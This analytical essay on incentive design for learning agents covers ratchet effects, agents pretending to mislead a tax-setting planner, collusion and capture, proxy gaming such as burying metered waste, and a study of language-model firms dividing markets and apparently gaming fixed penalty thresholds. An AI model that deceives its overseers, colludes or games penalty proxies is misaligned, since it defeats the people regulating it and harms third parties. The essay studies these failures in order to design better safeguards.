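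If the agent holds its activity to 8 units in the first period, it earns 48, which is 2 less than it could have earned. The planner infers an untaxed level of 8 and sets a tax of 2. The agent could now earn 32 by doing 8 units, but the planner would then infer the true level of 10 and raise the tax to 4. If the agent does 6 units instead, it earns 30 and the tax stays at 2. It gains 12 in every later period for an initial loss of 2.

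The agent gains even more from a bigger pretence. If it holds its activity to 6 in the first period, it gives up 8, but the planner then sets no tax and the agent earns 42 from then on. If the planner also pays subsidies to raise activity to its target, an agent that starts below 6 can receive a subsidy instead of paying a tax.

The planner still gets the 6 units it wanted, because the agent has to keep up the pretence. But at a tax of 2, the planner loses half its revenue, 12 out of 24. The harm rises only if the agent drops the pretence, for example in a final period, or if the planner also uses its mistaken estimate to choose the target.

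If each unit of an activity does a known harm of 4, the planner can charge 4 per unit whatever agents do, so they gain nothing by pretending to have different preferences. The planner has to learn about their preferences when it wants to hit a fixed target, raise revenue, or tax an activity whose harm per unit depends on the total amount.

### Ten agents and one tax

Suppose ten such agents pay the same tax, which the planner bases on their average activity. If one agent holds its activity to 8 in the first period, the average is 9.8 and the tax becomes 3.8. If it keeps to 6 units in the next period, it gains 1.2 compared with a tax of 4. If all ten agents hold their activity to 8 in the first period, the tax becomes 2 and each gains 12 by keeping to 6 units in the next.

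The lone pretender can't even keep its gain of 1.2. At a tax of 3.8, the other nine agents do 6.2 units, the average is 6.18, and the planner raises the tax to 3.98. To hold the tax at 3.8, the pretender would always have to do 2 units less than the most profitable amount, which would lower its earnings by 2 per period. The next table shows what an agent earns per period once the tax has settled, if pretending means always doing 2 units less than the most profitable amount.

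| Other agents that pretend | Earnings if this agent is honest | Earnings if it pretends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 30.4 | 30.0 |

Each agent earns more by being honest, whatever the others do, yet all of them earn more if everyone pretends than if nobody does. Misleading the planner is therefore a public goods game, in which the public good is a low tax and the honest agents are the free riders. (A lone agent can still gain 0.18 per period with a smaller pretence of about 0.6 units. With six agents or fewer, even a pretence of 2 units pays without help.)

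Colluding agents can solve this problem in the same ways that groups solve other cooperation problems. An honest agent among nine pretenders gains only 0.42 per period, so one punishment point, which removes 3 in the standard design, would cancel the gain from seven periods of honesty. Peer punishment can support collusion against a tax as easily as it supports contributions to a common pot. The colluding agents would need to see each other's activity, though, because they can't tell from the average who was honest.

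Simple learning agents may not find this outcome. An agent that tries pretending while the others stay honest loses 0.8 per period, so it learns to stop, and ten agents are unlikely to start pretending at once by chance. The danger is greater if training rewards agents for their combined earnings, or if developers compare versions of a policy that all ten agents share. Either method favours pretending because it compares 18 with 30. These conclusions follow from the arithmetic, but nobody appears to have tested them on a planner of this kind.

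### The ratchet effect

Economists call the one-agent version of this problem the ratchet effect. In Soviet planning, a factory that beat its target one year could expect a higher target the next, so managers had a reason to hold output back. The same incentive exists wherever good performance leads to harsher terms later.

Workers on piece rates have faced the group version. At the Hawthorne works near Chicago in the early 1930s, researchers watched a group of workers restrict their output and hit colleagues on the arm for working too fast, which from the employer's point of view was punishing cooperators. One reason the workers gave was that they feared management would cut the rate.

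The standard remedy is for the planner to commit to not using what it learns, or to using it slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues develop the second idea in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2026). In a Stackelberg game, a leader, such as a planner, commits to a rule and a follower then responds. A non-myopic follower may accept a worse result now to mislead the leader and do better later. If the leader's algorithm reacts as little as possible to each observation, followers gain less by misleading it and come close to acting in their immediate interest.

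The one-agent example shows how this works. Suppose the planner watches for *L* periods before setting any tax, and the agent values each period's earnings at 90 percent of the previous period's. The agent has to pretend for the whole time before it benefits. Its most profitable pretence is

6 × 0.9ᴸ / (1 − 0.9ᴸ) units,

which is 3.2 units if the planner waits 10 periods, 0.8 if it waits 20 and 0.3 if it waits 30. The pretence never disappears entirely, and in the meantime the agent does nearly 10 units a period without paying any tax. A very patient agent would hardly be deterred, because the delay costs it little.

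### What the guarantees assume

Adaptive incentive design aims to build planners that learn agents' preferences and set good incentives at the same time. Researchers usually measure success by regret, the total loss over time compared with a planner that had full information from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Many of the guarantees assume that agents are myopic, meaning they respond only to the current incentive. In Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, the planner sometimes posts random incentives to learn how agents respond, and otherwise posts the incentives that are best under its current estimates. Its average regret vanishes provided that each agent immediately picks its best response to the posted incentive, an assumption the paper calls idealised.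 An agent that always behaved as if its untaxed level were 8 would lead such a planner to the wrong estimate, and more observations would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

A second paper by the same three researchers, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), allows agents' choices to affect each other's costs. It assumes that the agents play a Nash equilibrium after each incentive is posted, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own action alone. That assumption rules out collusion as well as foresight. Ten agents that agree to pretend are not in a Nash equilibrium of the current period, since each would earn more in that period by being honest.

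*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling agents with foresight. Its agents share an environment that changes over time, such as the level of pollution in a game between neighbouring countries, and plan their actions over a whole season. The planner announces taxes and subsidies at the start of each season and learns from noisy observations at the end. Over many seasons, the planner's average regret falls to zero, and so does the average gap between the taxes it collects and the subsidies it pays. But the agents ignore how their behaviour will affect the next season's taxes, which an agent trying to mislead the planner would consider.

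Other guarantees cover agents that are still learning their own interests. In *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023), the agent doesn't know at first which of its options pays best, and it doesn't try to learn how the planner works. The planner sees only which option the agent picks, and its guarantee requires a limit on how often the agent fails to pick its best option. An agent that misled the planner by picking a worse option in every period would exceed that limit. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) lets the agent depart arbitrarily from its apparent best choice with some probability, which might cover occasional attempts to mislead the planner but probably not constant pretence.

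The planner's regret can depend heavily on whether the agent is myopic. *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a planner that explores for a while and then commits to an incentive. Against a myopic agent, the planner's regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T*. But a far-sighted agent may find it worthwhile to make that regret grow in proportion to *T*, so that the average loss per round never shrinks.

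### How much manipulation can a planner withstand?

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) covers the range between these two cases, for one planner and one agent whose preferences depend on a private number, its type. The planner announces how it will estimate the type and how its incentive will depend on the estimate. The agent then chooses how far to depart from its myopic best response in each round. A departure of *m* lowers the agent's payoff by an amount proportional to *m*², but can change the planner's later estimates. Unless its type is zero, the agent prefers some false estimate to the true one.

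The key quantity is the manipulation budget *C*, a limit on the expected sum of the agent's squared departures over all *T* rounds. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the planner's worst-case regret is of the order of

max{log *T*, min{*C*, *T*}}

The consequences for three budgets are as follows:

| Manipulation budget | Regret grows like | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | log *T* | Shrinks to zero |
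| √*T* | √*T* | Shrinks to zero |
| Proportional to *T* | *T* | Does not shrink |

No estimation rule based on past observations can beat this rate. The planner can achieve it by correcting all past observations for the effect of its own estimates and then averaging them, even if it doesn't know the agent's budget.

The proof that nothing does better uses imitation. An agent of one type can copy another by adding the same offset to its behaviour in every round, so that the planner sees exactly what it would see from the other type. If the planner is good at telling types apart, this copying becomes profitable, because the planner will reliably give the imitator the treatment meant for the other type. An agent whose untaxed level is 10 does this when it imitates one whose level is 8. Its squared departure is 4 in each round, or 4*T* over *T* rounds, which puts it in the bottom row of the table.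 With a fixed budget of 400, it could continue the imitation for only 100 rounds.

The theorem's weakness is that it assumes a limited budget for manipulation. An agent loses something in each round it pretends but gains in each later round, so if it gains on balance, it has no reason to stop. A designer can use the theorem to work out how much damage a given amount of manipulation can do, but needs something else, such as audits or a limited number of rounds, to keep that amount small.

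Güçlü and colleagues also show that manipulation can help the planner. In their example, a badly designed rule estimates the agent's type at 46 percent of its true value on average. The agent's target is an estimate three times the true value, so its first small manipulations push the estimate in the right direction. By their formula, a manipulation budget of 0.0003 per round reduces the planner's average regret by only about 0.3 percent, and a budget of 0.01 raises it by about 6 percent. Improving the estimation rule would be a more sensible way to correct the low estimates.

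The theorem applies to a single agent, so it doesn't cover collusion. The ten-agent example suggests that collusion makes manipulation much easier. To lower the average by 2 units, the agents have to cut 20 units in total. If they share this equally, each cuts 2 units, which is a squared departure of 4 per agent and 40 in total. If one agent made the whole cut, the squared departure would be 400, and an agent that does only 10 units to begin with can't cut 20.

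### Taxing a group for its total pollution

Sometimes the planner can observe only the total. Segerson and Wu (2006) explain that regulators can't readily observe emissions from diffuse sources, so they can't use an ordinary tax on each polluter's emissions. A typical example is fertiliser that washes off many farms into one lake. This is a large problem in practice. According to Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006), improvements in American surface water since the Clean Water Act amendments of 1972 have come mainly from sources such as factories and wastewater treatment plants.

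In 1988, Kathleen Segerson proposed basing each polluter's payment on the pollution of the whole group. Suppose ten polluters have the same earnings as the agents above, and the target for their total is 60 units. Each polluter pays 4 for every unit the total is above 60 and receives 4 for every unit it is below. An extra unit then costs its emitter 4, as it would under an individual tax. Each polluter chooses 6 units, so the total is 60, nobody pays or receives anything, and each earns 42.

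The ten polluters can do far better by acting together. When one of them cuts a unit, each of the ten receives 4 more, or 40 in total, while the one that cuts loses at most 10 in earnings. If they all stop polluting, each collects 4 × 60 = 240, and the planner pays out 2,400 to eliminate pollution that was worth allowing. Each polluter would still be tempted to cheat, because going back to 6 units while the others stay at zero raises its payoff from 240 to 258.

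Two other rules lead to different results:

| Rule | Each polluter acting alone | All ten acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Tax above 60, subsidy below | 6 units | 0 units |
| Tax above 60, no subsidy | 6 units | 6 units |
| Each pays a fixed fine of 20 if the total exceeds 60 | 6 or 10 units | 6 units |

The fixed fine has two stable outcomes. If everyone else keeps to 6 units, a polluter that goes up to 10 gains 8 and pays a fine of 20. If everyone else is at 10, no single polluter can bring the total down to 60, so each might as well stay at 10 and pay. All of them prefer the first outcome, in which each earns 42 instead of 30, but they need a way to coordinate on it.

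Communication should therefore help under a fixed fine. *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2006) tested Segerson's instruments in the laboratory and found that communication had a large effect on how groups performed and made the instruments with fixed fines more efficient. By the same reasoning, communication should make a tax with subsidies less efficient, because it helps polluters agree to cut too much. Dropping the subsidy removes the reward for doing so without weakening the individual incentive at the target. But polluters who expect the total to stay below 60 then have no reason to cut further.

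### Firms that divide a market

Programs can also coordinate without talking. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) examines collusion between firms run by language models. It tests rules that protect market competition rather than a tax, but it shows how such agents respond to a written prohibition and to real penalties.

Two firms repeatedly chose how much to make of two products in a Cournot market, where the price falls as total output rises. The firms did not communicate, but each saw the other's past output and kept notes from round to round. The study was designed to replicate an experiment by Lin and colleagues. In that experiment, the price of each product was 100 minus half the total output, and each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50.

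With those figures, if two firms each maximise their own profit, each makes 46.7 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 26.7 of the other. The price is 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market this way raises profits by about a quarter at the customers' expense.

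Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompt included a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored output and market shares and applied published penalties, which rose from a warning through fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit to temporary suspension. Firms could also earn credits that reduced their penalties, and each round they received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

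Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. The researchers measured how concentrated each product's market was and how far each firm specialised in one product, compared with the competitive outcome. They combined the two measures into a score from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Prohibition only | Rules with sanctions |
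|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the 0–4 scale | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs rated strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The prohibition alone made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it (3.60) than with no rules (2.93). Rules with sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The study's extremely small *p*-values come from comparing individual runs, which are not independent within a pairing. Treating each pairing as one observation gives *p* = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six pairings in this test, and the six pairings came from only three models.

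Publishing the penalties was usually not enough to deter firms. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the probability of a sanction times its size must be at least the gain from colluding to deter firms. With Lin's figures, the gain is 356 per round and the lowest fine on a divided market is 630, so that fine would deter firms only if they expected it more than half the time.

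The third condition also differed from the second in more than its sanctions. Its firms received regular notices about their own conduct, while firms in the second saw the same fixed text every round. A fourth condition, with notices but no fines, would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the program penalised firms for the same things the researchers used to measure collusion. Concentration here is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms share a market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. Firms could get relief from penalties only once concentration was 0.65 or less, which a split of 77 to 23 satisfies. With Lin's costs, the competitive level is 0.54, so the average under sanctions would be about 0.63, just inside the limit. This would be consistent with firms having learned how much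 market division the rules tolerated, although an average can't establish that. The researchers list gaming of fixed thresholds as a risk.

The scale also doesn't measure harm to customers. In Lin's experiment, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities, the price would be 57.5, which is below the competitive price, and each firm would earn slightly less than it would by competing. This would still score as severe collusion on the 0–4 scale. Total profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800 per run under sanctions, but fines account for part of the fall.

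### Capture

The firms in the Cournot study could not influence the rules, because the thresholds were fixed in advance and an ordinary program applied them without using a language model. Capture, by contrast, occurs when regulated agents shape the planner's decisions in their own favour.

The standard economic model of this comes from Jean Tirole's 1986 paper on collusion in organisations. In the model, a supervisor reports to a principal on an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the principal would use against the agent, and the agent can pay the supervisor to hide it. Suppose an inspector discovers that the agent in the first example has an untaxed level of 10, not 8. Hiding this saves the agent 12 per period, so it would pay a bribe of up to 12.

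A contract is collusion-proof if it leaves the parties no side deal worth making. Here, the planner could pay the inspector at least 12 for the evidence, which is more than the agent would offer to hide it. Tirole showed that in his model the principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts, since it can build the result of any side deal into the contract. Preventing collusion can still be expensive, and in this example the reward uses up all of the extra revenue. The reward can be smaller if secret payments lose value, as they do when the parties have to disguise them. If only half of a bribe reaches the inspector, a reward of 6 is enough.

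When ten agents share one tax, hiding the evidence is worth a combined 120 to them. Each would rather the others paid the bribe, so they must first solve their own cooperation problem. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later examined agents who collude without knowing each other's private information, and found settings in which the planner can prevent collusion at no extra cost.

A learned planner may have no supervisor to bribe, but agents could still capture it by influencing the data it learns from. The planner in the AI Economist observes past incomes before setting each year's rates, so agents could in principle earn less in one year to get lower rates in the next. Zheng and colleagues measured a different kind of tax gaming, in which agents timed their income under rates the planner had already set. It remains a conjecture that learning agents would capture a tax-setting planner,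 alone or together. Researchers could test it by training the same agents under two planners that charge the same rates on average, only one of which responds to the agents' incomes. They could then check whether the agents hold down their incomes under the responsive planner.

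## How can an agent reduce its penalty without reducing the harm?

An agent can lower its tax bill without influencing the tax rate. Planners can rarely charge for harm directly, so they charge for a proxy, such as a meter reading or a firm's revenue. Anything that lowers the proxy lowers the penalty, and a self-interested agent will choose the method that loses it the least reward, regardless of the effect on the harm.

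The factory owner from the first section can treat a tonne of waste for 20 euros or tip it into the river for nothing. Suppose the owner can also bury it for 5 euros, which does 60 euros of damage to nearby wells, and that only waste tipped into the river is metered.

| | Harm to others | Owner's cost, no tax | Owner's cost, river tax of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the waste | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tip it into the river | 50 | 0 | 50 |
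| Bury it | 60 | 5 | 5 |

The tax makes the owner switch from tipping to burying. The metered harm falls from 50 to zero, but the actual harm rises from 50 to 60. A tax of 500 would have the same effect, and a tax below 5 would leave the owner tipping, so no tax on the river alone leads to treatment.

In general, suppose an action costs an agent *c* and lowers the proxy by *p* units, each of which carries a penalty of λ. The action pays if

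λ*p* > *c*

The harm that the action prevents, *h*, does not appear in this condition. The penalty fully corrects the agent's incentives only if λ*p* equals *h* for every action the agent could take. Compared with tipping, treatment saves 50 in tax and prevents 50 of harm. Burying also saves 50 in tax but adds 10 of harm.

The obvious remedy is to tax burying too. If the planner can't detect burying, it could keep the river tax and pay the owner 16 euros for each tonne treated. Treatment would then cost the owner 4 euros a tonne, less than burying. The planner would still have a measurement problem, though, because it would have to check that the owner really treated the waste.

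### Measured and unmeasured tasks

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in which an agent divides its effort among several tasks, not all of which are measured. If working more on one task makes it harder to work on another, a stronger incentive for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. It may then be best to give only a weak incentive for the measured task, or none.

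Suppose a worker willingly spends six hours a day maintaining two pipes and doesn't mind how the time is divided. A pipe that gets *h* hours of care leaks (6 − *h*)² litres. On a fixed wage, the worker follows instructions and spends three hours on each pipe, so each leaks 9 litres. If the employer then meters one pipe and fines the worker for its leaks, the worker will spend all six hours on that pipe. It stops leaking, but the other leaks 36 litres, twice the previous total. Even a tiny fine has this effect, because the worker has no other reason to prefer one split of the hours to another.

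Holmström and Milgrom also considered how to divide tasks between jobs. An employer can put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with a fixed wage. A designer of learning agents could do the same by assigning the two pipes to different agents, so that a penalty on one pipe can't draw effort away from the other.

### Cartel fines that raise prices

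Lowering the proxy is sometimes harmful in itself. Competition authorities base cartel fines on revenue, and a cartel can lower its revenue by raising its price and selling less, which hurts customers more.

Suppose a cartel sells 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and each unit costs 40 to make. The next table gives its most profitable price under three kinds of fine that cost it similar amounts on average. The overcharge is the cartel's price minus the competitive price, which is 40 in this example.

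| Expected fine | Price | Units sold | Average cost of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% of revenue | 75 | 25 | 375 |
| 40% of profit | 70 | 30 | 360 |
| 20 for each euro of overcharge | 60 | 40 | 400 |

Only the fine on the overcharge gives the cartel a reason to charge less. A fine of 20 percent of revenue leaves the cartel 80 cents of each euro, so its best price rises as if its unit cost had gone up from 40 to 50. A fine on profit doesn't change the best price, because the price that maximises the cartel's profit also maximises the 60 percent of profit it keeps.

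*How the design of cartel fines affects prices* (Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren, 2025) tested these three kinds of fine in a laboratory with 279 people. Participants set prices in three-firm markets and could vote to form cartels, which let them discuss prices but exposed them to fines. The expected fine was the same in every condition. Market prices were lowest with fines on the overcharge and highest with fines on revenue, where cartels charged more than a monopolist would without fines.

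In theory, fines on the overcharge should also make cartels less stable, but Engilbertsson and colleagues found no significant differences in how often people formed cartels or how common cartels were. The fines affected prices only by changing what cartels charged. Revenue is easier to measure than the overcharge, which requires the authority to estimate what the price would have been under competition, but fines based on revenue gave the worst result in this study.

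### The day-care fine

A penalty can also fail when the proxy is close to the harm, if it weakens whatever was already limiting the harm. The best-known example comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where staff had to stay after the four o'clock closing time whenever parents came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late arrivals for 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was about the price of 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting. The centres dropped it without explanation at the start of week 17. Average late arrivals per centre each week were as follows:

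| | Before (weeks 1–4) | Fine in force (weeks 5–16) | After (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose over the first few weeks of the fine, settled at about twice its original level and stayed there after the fine ended. The increase occurred in all six centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. Their contract said nothing about lateness, so they may have feared that a centre would eventually exclude their child, and the fine led them to think that the worst consequence was losing 10 shekels. The second is that parents had seen the teachers' extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Both can explain why lateness didn't fall back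 when the fine ended, though the second also assumes that people keep treating the service as a commodity once it has had a price.

Suppose a parent values coming late at *v* shekels, and guilt or fear of exclusion makes lateness feel as bad as losing *s* shekels. Without the fine, the parent comes late if *v* > *s*. If the fine reduces *s* to *s*′, the parent comes late if *v* > 10 + *s*′. Lateness therefore becomes more attractive if

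*s* − *s*′ > 10

Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would still deter parents. The fine they studied was also a crude measure of the burden on staff, because parents paid nothing for being nine minutes late and no more for being thirty minutes late than for being ten.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein criticised the result. In remarks quoted on Econlib, he said that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a repeat with ten centres over 18 weeks, whose managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Lateness again rose in the six centres with the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The families that had been late most often beforehand increased their lateness the most. The repeat answers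 part of the criticism, but it is a short preliminary note by the same two researchers.

The opposite happened in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, where 32 after-school centres began fining late parents in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents about the scheme and justified it by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. All of these differences could have mattered, and the study can't separate their effects. Lateness was also already much rarer there, at 0.6 percent of pick-ups compared with roughly 5 percent in Haifa.

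*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) reports a contract game in which people accepted payment for a task and could then leave the work to their partner. Charging them for leaving the work did not change average performance, because cooperative people did less of the work when there was a charge and selfish people did more. When the money went to the experimenter instead of the partner, cooperative people kept to the contract more often, probably because they could no longer see the charge as compensation for their partner.

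Raising an existing fine may be safer than introducing a first one. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Drivers already knew that running a red light was an offence punished by a fine, so they could infer less from the increase about how seriously the authorities took it than they could have from a first fine.

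A reinforcement learner that starts from scratch feels no guilt that a fine could displace. But the explanation based on information does not depend on guilt, so it could apply to any agent that is unsure how severe the sanctions are. A language model may also have learned restraint from human writing, and a small fine might weaken that restraint, though both ideas are conjectures.

### A penalty for being worse off

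*Inequity aversion* means disliking unequal outcomes. Economists proposed it to explain why people share and punish, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built it into the rewards of reinforcement learners. In its simplest form, agent *i* in a group of *N* earns *r*ᵢ and receives the reward

*r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

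where the sums run over all other agents *j*. The first penalty term grows with the amount by which others are ahead of the agent, and α is the envy weight. The second grows with the amount by which the agent is ahead of others, and β is the guilt weight. In the experiments, the agents compared smoothed averages of recent earnings, because agents rarely earn something at the same moment.

The envy term is meant to make cooperators punish free riders. But it measures only who is richer, so an agent can lower it by making a richer agent poorer, even if that agent has caused no harm.

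Suppose two agents play, and the poorer one pays one token to remove three from the richer one, who is at least two tokens ahead. The punisher loses one token, but the gap shrinks by two. Its reward changes by

−1 + 2α

which is positive if α is greater than 1/2. Now add a third agent that earns the same as the punisher. The gap to the target again shrinks by two, but the third agent is now one token ahead of the punisher. The change in reward is

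−1 + (α/2) × (2 − 1) = −1 + α/2

so α has to be greater than 2. With a fourth agent that is also level with the punisher, the new gaps cancel the reduction completely, and no envy weight makes punishment worthwhile. (The same arithmetic kept a punisher in a group of four from improving its position relative to the others' average in the evolutionary models.) In all three cases, it makes no difference how the target became rich.

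The fines in the experiments were much more powerful, costing the sender 1 and the target 50. Groups had five agents, and the best results came with an envy weight of 5. If the other three agents are level with the punisher, a fine closes a lead of *g* and opens three gaps of 1, so the punisher's reward changes by

−1 + (5/4) × (*g* − 3)

for any lead up to 49. This is positive once *g* exceeds 3.8. An agent therefore has an immediate reason to destroy 50 units of another agent's reward over a lead of four apples.

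An envy penalty also makes an agent's own earnings more valuable to it. For an agent behind everyone else, one more apple adds 1 to its earnings and reduces its envy penalty by 5. If the harm is taking apples too fast, the penalty gives the agent more reason to do it.

Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in two main games. In one of them, Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back in an area stripped bare. Ordinary learners overharvested, while envious agents fined others and harvested much more sustainably. Even one envious agent among five produced a large improvement. The agents who were ahead had presumably often taken too many apples, so relative earnings were a usable proxy for the harm. But the fines wasted a huge amount of reward.

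In Cleanup, the waste-clearing game that LIO agents also played, envy did not help. A fine can make staying in the orchard less attractive, but it doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked much better. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that is ahead can lower its guilt penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. This reduced the harm, and it was also the way to lower the penalty that lost the agent the least reward. Discarding its own reward would lose the agent more than it saved, since giving up one unit would lower the penalty by at most β, and the best results came with a β of 0.05. But guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

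In a smaller test, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one room started with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed all the remaining apples from the other room. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, and ordinary learners didn't. Envious agents did, even though the other agent had done nothing wrong.

The outcome measures in the main games don't record whom the agents fined, so the results can't show how many fines hit agents that harvested responsibly. In their theoretical account of why envy promotes cooperation, Hughes and colleagues assume that fines fall mainly on defectors. They suggest this could happen because cooperating may be the best way to avoid a punisher in Harvest, and because punishers avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation.

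One possible remedy is to base the envy penalty on what agents earned before any fines. Fining a richer agent would then no longer lower the penalty, so an agent would have no immediate reason to fine a neighbour who was merely lucky. But it would also have no immediate reason to fine an overharvester, and learners would again struggle to discover the delayed benefits of deterrence. In the experiments, the benefits of both envy and guilt disappeared when the penalties arrived late. A better proxy would compare only the gains from harmful actions, but the designer would have to specify which actions are harmful.

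### Moving the harm elsewhere

When there are several agents, a penalty on one can move the harm to another. Suppose that agents subject to a tax cut their activity by *D* units, that untaxed agents take over a fraction *f* of those units, and that each displaced unit does *k* times as much harm as before. Measured in original units, the total harm falls by

*D* × (1 − *kf*)

If *kf* is greater than 1, the tax increases the harm. For example, five taxed polluters might cut 4 units each, for a total of 20. If untaxed polluters take over 15 of those units with equipment that is twice as dirty, they add 30 units' worth of harm. The taxed group would still record a reduction of 20. Basing the charge on total pollution, as Segerson proposed for farms around a lake, would include the displaced units if they reach the same lake.

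An agent can also reduce its penalty by postponing the harm, just as agents in the AI Economist saved tax by shifting income between years. Many learning agents discount later rewards. If each step reduces the weight of a reward by 1 percent, a penalty of 50 that falls 100 steps later counts as only about 18 today. The agent would give up as much as 32 in reward to postpone the harm, even if its victims suffer just as much. If training ends before the penalty is applied, the agent avoids it altogether. To prevent this, a designer can impose the penalty when the agent causes the harm, or raise the penalty over time to offset the discount.

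Several agents can also cause harm together without any of them being penalised. Suppose a lake can absorb 30 units of fertiliser without damage, and the regulator fines any farm that releases more than 5. If ten farms release 4 units each, nobody pays a fine, but the lake receives 40 units.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) models a related failure called accidental steering. Each agent improves a measured variable that tracks its goal only up to some threshold. No agent can cross the threshold alone, but together they can, and beyond it, improving the measurement further works against their goals. This can happen without malice or coordination, because each agent fails to anticipate what the others will do. An agent that behaved well when trained alone may therefore cause harm in a group. The paper supports its argument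 with simple models and examples, not experiments.

Manheim also describes deliberate manipulation of a regulator. Some electricity markets use a known optimisation procedure to set prices and production. The energy company Enron could legally raise prices in its favour by choosing when to shut down power lines and plants for maintenance. The rules treated maintenance as a technical matter, but its timing affected the prices the procedure calculated.

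Penalties in two of the 2026 experiments also depended on proxies. The proxy was market concentration for the language-model firms in the Cournot market, and harm to the punisher for Tang and colleagues' agents. A direct test of either system would record the harm separately from the variable that triggers penalties and check whether the two diverge as the agents adapt.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

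Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but agents may collect these rewards without doing the task. For example, an agent that earns 1 for each unit of waste it clears can dump waste and clear it again indefinitely. Reinforcement learning has a well-known safeguard against rewards that agents can exploit in this way.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this with potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the extra reward

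γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. When we add up these extra rewards over an episode, with the same discounting, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. No behaviour can change it, so the best policy with the extra rewards is also the best policy without them.

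If the potential is −1 for each unit of waste in the river, clearing a unit adds 1 to the agent's reward and dumping one subtracts 1 (ignoring discounting), so repeatedly dumping and clearing waste gains the agent nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any extra reward that isn't based on a potential in this way will change the best policy in at least some environments.

A corrective penalty is meant to change the best policy, so it can't rely on this guarantee. Suppose we give the factory owner a potential of −50 for each tonne in the river. The owner loses 50 immediately for tipping a tonne, but gets it back when the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode, so tipping is still the best policy. If we didn't return the 50, the shaping reward would become a real tax, which would deter tipping but could again make burying attractive.

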